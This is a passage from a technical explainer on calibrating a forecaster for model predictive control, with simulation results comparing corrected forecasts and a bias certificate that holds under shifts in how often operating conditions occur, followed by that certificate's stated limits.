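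Preciado tested the idea in a simulation whose environment has a normal and a dangerous mode. The original forecaster predicts the probability of danger from a warning signal and leaves out two physical variables, including velocity. One correction uses the controller's sensitivities r, and the other uses ordinary polynomials in the signal and the physical variables. Both have ten parameters and use the same 10,000 calibration examples.

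| Forecast | Ordinary calibration error | Bias in the plan's predicted cost | Average cost | Risk of crossing the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.005 | 0.123 | 3.020 | 6.2% |
| Corrected with the controller's sensitivities | 0.014 | −0.009 | 2.942 | 5.4% |
| Corrected with general polynomials | 0.020 | −0.010 | 2.922 | 6.1% |

The original forecast had the best ordinary calibration error but led to the worst decisions. Both corrections removed most of the bias in the predicted cost. The general correction had the lower average cost in all 200 repetitions with new calibration data. The polynomials suited this simulation well, so the result may differ elsewhere, but it gives no reason to prefer a correction built around the controller. The general correction also had the higher risk of crossing the limit.

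The more useful result is a certificate that remains valid when operating conditions become more or less frequent. If the frequency of each condition is multiplied by 1 + tφ, where φ is the velocity on a centred scale and t is the strength of the change, the bias equals m₀ + t·m₁. Here m₀ is the average of r(a\*)(Y − V) in the original data, and m₁ is the average of φ·r(a\*)(Y − V) in the same data. Bounds on these two averages therefore give a bound on the bias for every t.

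With 100,000 new simulated episodes, Preciado certified with 95% confidence that the bias of both corrected forecasts stayed below 0.04 for every t between −0.8 and 0.8, but could not certify the original forecast for any t. At the stricter tolerances of 0.01 and 0.02, none of the three forecasts passed. Few plants could supply 100,000 independent episodes, and Preciado also knew the exact frequency of each condition.

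The certificate assumes that the forecaster, the controller and the distribution of outcomes in each condition stay the same, so a new controller would need a new certificate. It also assumes that the controller's actions do not affect the forecast quantity. This may be true of the feed temperature, but it is not true of the reactor temperature, so a plant model would need separate tests for different inputs.

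The certificate also applies only to the average value of the plan chosen at one moment, not to the sequence of plans that MPC makes as it replans. A forecast can give the right average value and still badly underestimate the chance of a runaway. A safety guarantee would need to bound that chance and ensure that the controller can still find a safe plan at every later step. A stability guarantee would need further assumptions about how the plant and the controller interact.
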